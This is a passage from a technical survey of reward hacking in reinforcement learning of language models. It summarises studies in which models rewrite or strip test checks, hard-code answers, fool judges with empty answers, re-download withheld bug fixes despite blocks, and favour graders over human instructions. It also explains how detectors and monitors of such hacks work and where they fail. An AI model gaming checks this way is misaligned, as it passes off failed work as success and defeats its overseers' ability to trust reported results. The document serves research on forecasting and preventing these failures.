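Descriptions of a hack can have a similar effect to examples. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for 500 GRPO steps on difficult CodeContests problems. The reward came from "leaky" tests with known loopholes, and a stricter evaluator that blocked them served as the gold measure. The models learned about the loopholes either from the prompt or from synthetic documents in an earlier stage of training.

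When the prompt described the loopholes, the leaky pass rate rose in all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Prompts that forbade hacking delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. True reward had little room to fall in these runs because the models could solve hardly any of the problems to begin with.

Models that had read the documents also learned to hack, although their prompts during reinforcement learning did not mention hacking. Three came to favour one loophole and the fourth another. The two Qwen models had some success on the strict evaluator, but mostly by hard-coding answers to the tests, so this gold measure overstated what they could do even though it blocked the three known loopholes.

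### Failed hacks, a retreat and a return

Hacking sometimes falls before it rises. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found that two small models attempted hacks from the first step, stopped, and later started again. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could rewrite the function that ran the tests, but no prompt suggested doing so.

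In about the first 10 steps, the models rewrote the tests in many rollouts but still failed, because their own programs could not pass the new checks. Between about steps 10 and 25, they mostly attempted legitimate solutions, with little success. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, this time removing all the checks. Successful hacks dominated the rest of the 200-step run. The pattern appeared in both models with all five random seeds.

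By the end of training, Phi-4-mini-instruct hacked 99.9% of test problems and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct hacked 78.9%. Wu and Tang then measured both models' coding ability with the tests locked, which shows whether a policy that hacks can still solve problems when hacking is blocked.

| Model | Benchmark | Solved after training with editable tests | Solved after training with locked tests |
|---|---|---|---|
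| Phi-4-mini-instruct | LeetCode | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 57.3% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | LeetCode | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HumanEval | 43.2% | 48.7% |

Closing the loophole after training therefore did not bring the hacking model up to the performance of a model trained without the loophole. The comparison is between two trained models, so it cannot show whether the hacking model lost skill or never gained it.

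Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned so little reward, and they tested this by varying how much honest reward was available. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept finding honest solutions and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of the problems, did return to it. In another set of runs, they limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower.

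### How scarce honest reward favours a hack

GRPO's update rule suggests why scarcity has this effect. A rollout's advantage, its standardised difference from the group's average score, determines how strongly the update reinforces it. With pass/fail rewards, if a share p of the group passes, each pass has an advantage of

√((1 − p)/p),

and each failure has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)).

If only one rollout out of eight passes, and it passes by hacking, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6. If five pass and one of them is a hack, the hack's advantage is about 0.8, the same as that of each honest pass. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero. Even if the rule did not divide by the group's spread, a hack that is the only pass would get more than twice the reinforcement of a hack among five passes.

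The following invented batch has eight easy prompts and one hard prompt, with eight rollouts for each. All passes on the easy prompts are legitimate. Only one rollout passes on the hard prompt, and it does so through a reward hack.

| Honest passes on the easy prompts | Total advantage of honest passes | Advantage of the hack | Hack's share of positive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 on each | 32.0 | 2.6 | 8% |
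| 6 of 8 on each | 27.7 | 2.6 | 9% |
| 7 of 8 on each | 21.2 | 2.6 | 11% |
| 8 of 8 on six prompts, 7 of 8 on two | 5.3 | 2.6 | 33% |
| 8 of 8 on all | 0 | 2.6 | 100% |

The hack gets the same reinforcement in every row, while the honest passes that compete with it get less and less. The hack's share of the reinforcement hardly changes as the easy prompts go from half solved to nearly solved, then rises sharply when they are fully solved. A hack could therefore be unimportant for most of a run and become important within a few steps, even though the tests and the hack stay the same.

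The same arithmetic can explain why hacks replace honest solutions that the model can already find. Suppose two of eight rollouts use a hack that always works, and the other six try to solve the problem honestly, with three succeeding. Each of the five passes has an advantage of 0.77, and each of the three failures has an advantage of −1.29. The hacks therefore average 0.77, while the honest attempts average −0.26 because half of them fail. The update favours hacking because the hack is more reliable.

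These simplified examples ignore the limits that training places on each update. They also treat each prompt's effect as separate, although a change learned on one prompt affects behaviour on others.

Wu and Tang's experiments with capped and easier tasks fit this explanation well, because more reward from honest solutions delayed or prevented hacking. Hu and colleagues' runs also fit it well, because honest passes were so rare that a hack would often have been the only success in its group. Deng and colleagues found that hacking begins sooner when training goes from easy problems to hard ones. In that order, the model may have little left to learn from the easy problems by the time it reaches the hard ones.

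They also found that hacking begins sooner with more rollouts per prompt, again as expected. If one rollout in 1,000 is a hack, about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain at least one, compared with 6.2% of groups of 64. A hack that is the only passing rollout in its group has an advantage of 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. But a higher hack rate before training did not always lead to an earlier onset in their runs. Onset also depends on what else is earning reward at the time.

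The pass/fail formula does not apply directly to Beigi and colleagues' run, because their reward gave partial credit for each test passed. Scarce honest reward also does not explain why gold reward started to fall while hacks were still uncommon. A simpler explanation is that the incomplete tests did not distinguish narrow programs from robust ones.

Sudden changes of this kind predate language-model training. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found abrupt drops in true reward with four of nine flawed proxies, in simulations of traffic and of a government's response to COVID. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. Small policies let a car merge onto a busy highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger policies stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left the people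 in that car stuck.

These four transitions occurred as the researchers made the policy network larger, so they are not evidence of a sudden change within a single run. The paper includes one curve over training time, from an Atari game in which the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. Proxy and true reward rose together at first, then true reward fell as training continued.

### Models that hacked slowly or not at all

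Six of the eight models in Countdown-Code ignored an open loophole when trained directly, and one still ignored it after seeing examples. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports a larger failure to get models to hack. The group built about 750 coding problems containing 26 types of loophole, with hints that could, in principle, let a model work out each one. It trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many variations of the training method. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

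In one run, the gap between the exploitable and secure verifiers grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this gap overstated the amount of hacking, because some of the exploitable verifiers had too few tests and also passed buggy programs that weren't hacks.

Other Qwen 3 models have readily learned to hack. In Wu and Tang's environment, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions hacked 79% and 75% of test problems after training. One likely reason for the difference is that a single trick worked on every problem there, so each success made the next more likely. EleutherAI spread 26 loopholes over its problems, about 29 problems per loophole if evenly split, and some were hard to exploit. A policy that found one loophole could rarely have used it again.

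Model families also differ in how often they hack unasked, even when they are about equally able to hack. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 types of loophole and tested them on 13 other types. When told to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still used about 25%, but Qwen's rate fell below 5%. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained GPT-OSS 20B with reinforcement learning on exploitable coding tasks. Earlier training to give the model a particular character and values did not prevent it from hacking.

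A run with no hacks is reassuring only about that combination of model, tasks and loopholes, because a hack that the policy never samples cannot earn reward, however large the loophole. This may also be why some habits never spread in CHERRL.

### Hacks in developers' own training runs

In most of these experiments, the researchers left a loophole open on purpose, and in some they also taught the model about it. Developers' own training runs provide evidence about unintended hacks. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one case. The team was training an agent to fix real bugs in public software projects, with tests to check each fix. The correct fix usually already exists in the project's public history, so the team removed the links and records that would have led the agent to it.

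This worked until the later stages of training, when many new hacks appeared. The team reports that as the model became more capable, the agent learned to get the answer by restoring the link to the public project or downloading the project's history by other means. The team did not want to cut off internet access entirely, because the agent needed it for legitimate work such as installing software. Instead, they blocked commands that combined a project's address with a download tool. Manual inspection suggested that this effectively stopped the hacks.

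The agent developed the hacks on its own late in the run, even though the team had already blocked the known way to hack the reward. With the block in place, the agent's average attempt still lengthened from 50 to 130 turns. The team attributes this to a growing ability to carry out long tasks, so longer attempts alone are not a sign of hacking.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces passages from a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues in which OpenAI models reason their way to cheating during training. In one passage, a model considers making a checking function accept everything. In another, a model considers skipping the requested work because the tests would not detect it. The passages show the models' intentions unusually clearly, but they are selected examples and do not show how often the models hacked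 or when the hacking began.

Rogero also summarises work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on how OpenAI's model o3 behaves when human instructions conflict with what its grading program rewards. The model tended to follow the grader over the human instructions, and this tendency grew stronger as training progressed. The finding concerns that tendency rather than the number of successful hacks.

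A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used the company's own training environments, but it belongs with the seeded experiments because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the hacks through prompts or synthetic documents. Hu and colleagues later adopted this method. Rogero reports that learning to hack in the Anthropic study sharply increased other misbehaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research.

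## How to forecast and detect the turn

Hacks can take over a coding run within a few dozen steps, so a team that waits for gold reward to fall may lose much of the run. Some warning methods work before training starts, while others need checkpoints from the run. Most predict when hacking will become common, which can be well after true reward peaks, as in Beigi and colleagues' main run.

### Simulating a run in advance

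SimHack, by Deng and colleagues, predicts when hacking will begin under an untried training recipe. It tracks only how often the policy solves each prompt correctly, hacks it, or does anything else, without using the model's parameters. To get the starting probabilities, the researchers sampled up to 1,024 rollouts per prompt from the untrained policy and labelled them.

At each simulated step, SimHack draws outcomes from the current probabilities. For example, 16 rollouts on one prompt might produce 2 correct solutions, no hacks and 14 other answers. SimHack scores these outcomes relative to their group, as GRPO would, and then updates the probabilities for all prompts, including those outside the batch. This lets a hack that succeeds on one problem spread to others.

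The update works on log-odds. For each prompt, let Δ be the change since the start of training in the log-odds of a hack relative to "other", with a second Δ for correct solutions. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, the rule is

new Δ = Δ + η(A·Δ + b),

where η follows the learning rate and A and b depend on the outcomes just drawn. A strengthens or weakens a change already under way, and b adds a new push, which can come from other prompts. The researchers fit the numbers behind A and b to the behaviour recorded at each step of a few reference runs.

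Suppose a policy starts with 10% correct solutions, 0.1% hacks and 89.9% other answers on a prompt. If training adds 1 to the log-odds of a correct solution and 5 to those of a hack, both relative to the other answers, the shares become 21% and 11%. Adding another 3 to the hack's log-odds raises its share to 72%. The first 5 units raise the hack rate by 11 points and the next 3 raise it by about 60, so a steady increase in log-odds can look like a sudden turn in the hack rate.

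Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs on LeetCode problems, using about 9,000 GPU-hours. The runs covered two model sizes and varied the prompt order, number of rollouts, learning rate and KL penalty. For the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all with the same recipe, and used it to predict the onset for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter version. Each prediction came from 100 simulated runs.

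SimHack's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, less than half the error of a forecast from five real runs of the same recipe. SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the five-run forecast. A simulator can be more accurate than five real runs because onset varies so much between runs that the median of five is unreliable.

One of the eight recipes had zero error for both methods, probably because none of the real or simulated runs reached the threshold, so the last step counted as the onset for all of them. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs. SimHack had almost no advantage in predicting the step by which a fifth of runs would be hacking, which is the more useful figure for a cautious team.

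The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. Simulating another recipe then takes almost no compute, apart from sampling the starting policy if it is new. But the recipe must use the same pool of prompts, so a team with new tasks needs new reference runs.

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four prompt orderings from a set they had designed to delay hacking. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings, and the policies solved slightly more problems without hacking before onset. They did not report real runs for the orderings the simulator ranked lower, so some of the delay may come from how the whole set was designed rather than from the simulator's choice.

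A forecast has to account for the whole training recipe because the hack rate before training does not determine the onset of hacking. Training on easy prompts first and sampling more rollouts per prompt can each cause an earlier onset.

### The arithmetic of discovery

Training can reinforce a hack only after the policy has sampled it. If each rollout is a hack with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains at least one with probability

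1 − (1 − p)^G.

As noted earlier, a hack that occurs in 0.1% of rollouts has a 1.6% chance of appearing in a group of 16 and a 6.2% chance in a group of 64. With 16 prompts per step, the chance that a step contains at least one such hack is 23% with 16 rollouts per prompt and 64% with 64 rollouts. The first hack therefore appears after four or five steps on average with 16 rollouts per prompt, and within two steps with 64. Discovery is quick at this frequency, so most of the wait before onset must come from reinforcement.

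The number of rollouts can determine whether the policy finds a rarer hack at all. A hack with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per rollout has a 54% chance of appearing at least once over 300 steps of 256 rollouts each. With four times as many rollouts, the chance is 95%.

The same formula gives the hack rates that a check before training can rule out. If a hack occurs in 0.1% of rollouts, a sample of 1,000 will contain no examples of it 37% of the time. Finding none in 1,000 rollouts rules out only rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

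### Initial frequency as a forecast

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (Jessica Li, Prime Intellect, 2026) tested how well a hack's initial frequency predicts when the hack emerges. Li trained Llama 3.2 1B to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run. A word is either present or absent, so it is clear when the policy has learned the hack.

| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
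|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Rarer words took longer, but even "Tuesday" was in 47.7% of stories by step 100. Li concludes that no level of rarity is safe. Above a frequency of about 1%, each doubling of frequency shortened the time by three to five steps. A steady increase in log-odds would produce roughly this pattern, since doubling a small probability adds about the same amount to its log-odds each time.

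The figures are too irregular to support Li's description of the relationship as flatter below 1%. "Ocean" and "copper" took almost the same time, while "Tuesday" took more than twice as long. The three frequencies match one, two and three occurrences in 640 samples. If Li estimated them from 640 samples, they are too uncertain to rank the words.

Li's other experiments support this, although it seems to contradict Deng and colleagues' finding about initial hack rates. In these experiments, the rewarded word was "silver" and the prompt set out rules for a short text. Li changed only how the rules counted towards the reward, so "silver" started at the same frequency each time. When a text had to satisfy every rule to earn any task reward, the policy almost never succeeded, and "silver" appeared in half of the texts after 38 steps. When only the easiest rule counted, the policy always succeeded,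 and "silver" took 47 steps to reach that level. When the task reward was the average score across seven rules, the policy could keep improving at the task, and "silver" took 77 steps.

When the recipe is fixed, initial frequency helps predict which of several hacks will spread first, but it is a poor guide to which of several recipes will last longer. Small changes to the prompt also affected when a hack spread. Telling the 1-billion-parameter model not to write about metals made "silver" rise at step 41 instead of step 64, and the 3-billion-parameter model showed a smaller shift in the same direction.

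### Which loophole the policy will find first

In Li's experiments, the scorer rewarded the chosen word every time it appeared. A language-model judge accepts some bad answers more readily than others, so frequency alone is not enough. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two factors to get what they call exposure:

exposure = rollouts per step × share of rollouts with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts.

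With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of rollouts and passes 80% of the time has an exposure of about 2.0 rewarded rollouts per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of rollouts but passes only 10% of the time has an exposure of about 1.0. The rarer pattern should therefore spread first.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a judge as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 kinds of empty answer known to fool judges, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model were of these kinds, so they fine-tuned the model on examples to make such answers more common.

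A pattern took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first to take hold was always the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most readily was first in only six of these runs, and the most frequent pattern in only two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as expected if a pattern needs a certain number of rewards before it takes hold.

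Before ten further runs, the researchers also used exposure to predict which pattern would appear first, and recorded their predictions. Nine were correct. In some runs, a second pattern later replaced the first, which the judge accepted less often. Exposure measured before training does not predict these replacements.

A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether policies would exploit it. One verifier was more accurate than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, against 13% for the original model. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three.

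All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. On easy ones, even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 stayed flat. The judges already accepted most of the policy's answers to easy problems, so an accepted hack scored closer to its group's average and got less than half the reinforcement it got on hard problems. Li saw hacking on very easy tasks, but there the hidden word earned a bonus on top of the task reward. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, a hack replaced the solution and could earn no more than a correct answer.

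### Estimating rare hacks from early checkpoints

Once a run has started, a team could watch whether the probability of a hack is rising while it is still too low to measure by ordinary sampling. EleutherAI tried this with importance sampling, which makes a rare event happen more often and then corrects for the interference. The researchers wrote the first words of the policy's reasoning for it, choosing openings likely to lead to a hack, and let the policy finish. The estimate is the average, over all completions, of

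hack × (probability that the policy writes this opening) / (probability that the source writes it),

where "hack" is 1 if the completion is a hack and 0 otherwise, and the source is the model that supplied the openings. If 4% of completions are hacks and the policy is 10,000 times less likely than the source to write those openings, the estimated hack rate is 4 in a million.

The method depends on openings that the policy might plausibly write. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on hacked solutions without reasoning, then had the copy reason before answering. The copy still hacked in about a third of cases, usually after reasoning about how to do so, and the first few words it wrote became the openings. Because the fine-tuning had not directly trained the reasoning, the openings stayed close to the original model's style. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to hacks far less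 often.

A low importance-sampling estimate of the hack rate cannot show that a run is safe, because the estimates were far too low early in training. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 1 in 330 million, while ordinary sampling found a rate of about 1 in 3,400. By checkpoint 44, the estimate was 1.2% and the measured rate was 6.6%. At checkpoint 76, the estimate was 140%, which is impossible, and the measured rate was 35%.

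EleutherAI traced the early failure to how the first hacks arise. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of successful hacks followed reasoning that contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass". The model had beaten the checker without planning to, so openings that plan a hack miss these cases. By checkpoint 44, only 17% of hacks lacked such words. Beigi and colleagues saw a similar change in their run, where the model's reasoning at first described a hack as a proper solution.

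The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the estimates' slope over the first few checkpoints to predict whether the model would eventually use each type of hack in more than 10% of attempts. AUC is the chance that a type of hack that emerged scores higher than one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The slope up to about step 5 gave an AUC of 0.90, and the slope up to about step 14 gave 1.00. With Claude's openings, the AUC was 0.27 and 0.52 at the same two points.

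EleutherAI considers this test too easy. It had only 16 cases, and eight of the ten in which no hack emerged came from models trained on unrelated data. The slope mainly had to separate a model trained on hacks from models that were not. The training was also supervised fine-tuning on examples of hacks, so the method has not yet predicted anything in a reinforcement learning run.

### Questioning the policy during training

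Beigi and colleagues looked for signs that a policy understands hacks before it starts using them. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy the same set of programming problems with finished solutions, some of them hacks. They asked it whether each solution was correct, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and whether some mechanism could let it pass without solving the problem. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5.

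In the main run, the three abilities crossed the researchers' threshold in order: assessing correctness near step 27, recognizing what the tests would accept near step 47, and reasoning about the exploit near step 103. Sustained hacking began about 60 steps later.

To forecast hacking, the researchers combined the answers into one score, the share of known hacks for which the policy did well on all three questions. Sustained hacking was about 20 steps away at a score of about 0.55, about 40 steps away at about 0.35, and more than 60 steps away at 0.15.

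The score helped predict later hacking even after accounting for the current hack rate. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of solutions were hacks, those with high scores averaged a 37% hack rate twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. That 37% was also higher than the 25% reached by low-scoring checkpoints where 15 to 30% of solutions were already hacks.

Reading the model's reasoning was less informative, because about a third of the exploit mechanisms it could explain when asked did not appear in its reasoning during training. Directions in the model's internal activations gave a slightly earlier signal than the questions, at about steps 22, 43 and 96. But the researchers derived these directions from the step-200 checkpoint, when hacking already dominated, so a team could not have used them during that first run.

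The score measures how well a policy can distinguish passing the tests from doing the task, not how often it will exploit the difference. Both were low in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored only 0.10 and hacked 8% of the time, and higher in the 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.78 and hacked 65% of the time. But Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score in a comparison of model families, 0.82, and hacked only 48% of the time.

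### When the reward changes

Beigi and colleagues showed this difference by changing the reward partway through training. They copied the policy at about step 180, when its hack rate was 40% and its score was 0.74, and continued training the copies with different rewards.

With the gold tests as the reward, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the flawed tests. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to appear in the original run.

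The policy could still explain the hacks throughout, and the researchers link the quick return to this retained ability. The remaining hacks may also account for part of the quick return. A policy that still hacks 3% of the time samples several hacks in a typical batch, so training can reinforce them without a long period of discovery.

If a team uses these questions as an alarm, a high score after a reward repair means that another loophole could bring hacking back quickly, even if the policy has stopped hacking. When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes in the original tests, hacks using the third rose to between 49% and 61% of solutions within 60 steps, depending on which one was left open. The policy's ability to explain the remaining hack rose 12 to 17 steps before it began using that hack more often. Only random rewards made the overall score fall back, to about 0.15.

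### Detecting hacks behind plausible reasoning

The agent that Wang and colleagues built for judge-based rewards searches a run's prompts, answers and scores, but some hacks leave little trace there. For example, a model may take the answer from a hint in the prompt and then write a convincing derivation. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIFT, a method that examines how the model's parameters would have to change to make each answer more likely. GRIFT computes this gradient for a small set of added parameters, compresses it and uses the result to sort the answers into two clusters. A strong language model then inspects 16 answers from each cluster to identify which one contains the hacks.

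The researchers tested GRIFT on checkpoints where hacks were present but not yet dominant. They scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged answers that were hacks and the share of hacks that were flagged. On coding problems with leaked hints, GRIFT scored about 80%, a method that cuts the reasoning short to see whether the model already has the answer scored about 60%, and a language model that read the reasoning scored about 10%. In a mathematics run, GRIFT detected hacks from the earliest checkpoints, before hacking became dominant around step 20.

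GRIFT performed worse once more than 90% of answers were hacks, because its clustering tends to make groups of similar size. It could also perform worse for the same reason when hacks are very rare, which is when an early warning would be most valuable.

### What the detectors already know

A monitor that uses only the training record cannot detect when the verifier accepts wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this by comparing two cases with the same verifier. In one, every answer it accepts is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The policy gets the same rewards and makes the same updates in both, so the prompts, answers, scores and gradients follow the same distribution. An alarm based only on that record would go off equally often whether or not there were any accepted wrong answers. More logging does not help, because the log still would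 not show which accepted answers are correct.

Every method here gets that information from outside, usually from someone who already knew the hack. SimHack needs a rule that labels each rollout, and exposure needs a list of patterns to count. EleutherAI trained the model that supplies its openings on working exploits, and Beigi and colleagues questioned the policy about a fixed set of known hacks. GRIFT relies least on such knowledge, because the model that inspects the clusters gets no description of the loophole, but its tests used hacks chosen in advance, namely leaked answers and multiple-choice guessing.

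Checking accepted answers by hand is another source of outside information. If 5% of accepted answers are hacks, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 1% are hacks, a sample of about 300 is needed for the same chance. The person checking also has to recognise the hack when they read it, and a program that fails only on unusual inputs is harder to spot than one that rewrites its tests.

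The experiments also used open models, mostly with 20 billion parameters or fewer, and loopholes that the researchers had planted or catalogued. In Qwen3-Coder-Next's training, by contrast, the late hacks appeared after the team had blocked the route it knew about. A forecast built on labels for that route would have had no data on these hacks.

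## What a KL penalty does and does not prevent

A KL penalty can restrain reward hacks that nobody foresaw, because it penalizes any shift in the policy's output probabilities away from the reference model. But the penalty depends only on the size of that shift, so it holds back a real improvement as strongly as a hack that was equally rare under the reference model.

Training with the penalty maximises

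average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r is the proxy reward, π the policy and π₀ the reference policy. At the optimum, r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) has the same value for every response y. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability to that response would raise the objective. Solving for π gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy under the penalty is therefore the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β).

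### A rare hack under the penalty

Suppose the reference policy produces a hack in 0.1% of its responses, and the hack scores 1 while everything else scores 0. The formula multiplies the odds of the hack by exp(1/β). When β is 0.2, the factor is 148 and the hack appears in 13% of responses. When β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the hack appears in 96%.

| β | Factor on the odds | Hack that starts at 1% | Hack that starts at 0.1% | Hack that starts at one in a million |
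|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.6% | 96% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 99.8% |

Halving β squares the factor, so a modest change in β can make the difference between a run with few hacks and one with almost nothing but hacks. A hack's initial rarity protects less than one might expect. A hack that starts at 0.1% of responses makes up more than half of them once β falls below 0.145. For a hack that starts a thousand times rarer, the threshold is 0.072.

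Suppose the reference policy also produces an honest solution in 0.1% of its responses, and the proxy gives that solution a score of 1 too. With β at 0.1, the hack and the honest solution each end up in about 49% of responses, and with β at 0.2, each ends up in about 11%. The two are equally common at any β. If the proxy scores the hack 0.2 higher than the honest solution, the hack becomes 7.4 times as common at β = 0.1 and 2.7 times as common at β = 0.2.

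The formula assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training has converged. A run may end long before convergence, and a hack that the policy never samples cannot be reinforced. The formula therefore describes the policy that a long run approaches, but not how long the run takes to approach it.

β also has no meaning apart from the scale of the reward. GRPO's usual division by the spread within each group changes that scale from prompt to prompt. If a share p of a group passes, the division turns a reward difference of 1 into 1/√(p(1 − p)). The result is 2 when half the group passes and about 8 when one rollout in 64 does. The same β is then four times weaker on the harder prompt, where a hack is more likely to be the only pass.

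The effect of a KL penalty also depends on how it is coded. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) describes how developers often clip the log of the probability ratio so that a few extreme samples don't destabilise training. Clipping makes the penalty less noisy but changes what it penalises. In the example with β at 0.2, if the code clips the log ratio for a whole response at 4, the penalty per hacked response stops growing once the hack is e⁴, or about 55, times as common as at the start. The optimum then moves from 13% hacks to about 86%.

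### Gold reward at a given KL

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in PPO runs where the policy and the proxy reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score, and runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold score against KL. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at a lower KL, so they describe its effect on the gold score as equivalent to early stopping.

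In the worked example of the fitted law, no penalty could therefore raise the gold reward above its peak of 1.48, and a penalty that let the run settle at a KL divergence of 200 nats would yield a gold reward of only 0.99.

At any given KL, the penalised runs also had a larger proxy-gold gap. This may be because the reweighted policy in the solution formula has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy at the same KL from the reference. The penalty thus makes training raise the proxy reward more per nat, but in these runs the extra proxy reward brought no extra gold reward.

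Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings for PPO. They add that PPO's own limit on each update slows the growth of KL from the starting policy. This indirect limit appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

The policy can keep changing after its KL divergence from the reference policy levels off. It can shift to behavior that has the same KL divergence but earns more proxy reward. A flat KL curve is therefore no evidence that true reward has stopped falling.

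### How much error a KL budget allows

If a proxy's errors are light-tailed, a limit on KL does limit the damage. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a standard inequality to show this. For any λ above zero,

average error under the policy ≤ (1/λ) · [ KL + log(average of exp(λ · error) under the reference policy) ].

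The bound is stated for the absolute difference between proxy and true reward, but it also holds for the signed error, proxy minus true reward. If the signed error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the best choice of λ gives a limit of σ·√(2·KL). At a KL of 2 nats, the proxy can overstate the policy's true reward by at most 2σ on average, and at 8 nats by at most 4σ.

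When the errors are heavy-tailed, the average of exp(λ · error) is infinite for every positive λ, so the inequality sets no limit. For example, suppose an error of at least x has probability 1/x³ under the reference policy, and a new policy produces outputs with errors that large slightly more often but otherwise behaves as before.

| Size of error | Probability under the reference policy | Share under the new policy | KL in nats | Proxy gain, at least | Chi-squared divergence |
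|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 10 | 10⁵ |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 0.034 | 1,000 | 10¹² |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.01% | 0.005 | 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |

Further down the table, the proxy gain grows without limit while KL shrinks towards zero. At least 99% of the outputs are the same as before, so true reward stays near its starting level. Kwa and colleagues proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies within any KL budget, however small, earn arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true reward than the starting policy. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, a one-in-a-billion error is only about 6σ, so producing it in 1% of outputs adds about 0.06σ to the proxy.

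Heavy-tailed errors seem uncommon in practice. For most current runs, the more relevant danger is the case in the first table, where a hack scores no higher than an honest solution but β is too small to suppress it.

### Chi-squared divergence

The last column of the heavy-tailed table gives chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far a policy has moved:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1.

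It squares the probabilities where KL takes a logarithm, so it is very large when a policy starts producing outputs that were almost impossible before. Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising it in place of KL, and their definition of a proxy as a reward correlated with true reward leads to a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

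gain in true reward ≥ [ gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ] / ρ.

To see why, we can split the proxy into a part proportional to true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. A policy with divergence χ² from the reference policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most √χ² standard deviations, which limits how much the remainder can contribute to the proxy's increase. The rest of the increase must come from the part proportional to true reward, so true reward must have risen by at least a corresponding amount.

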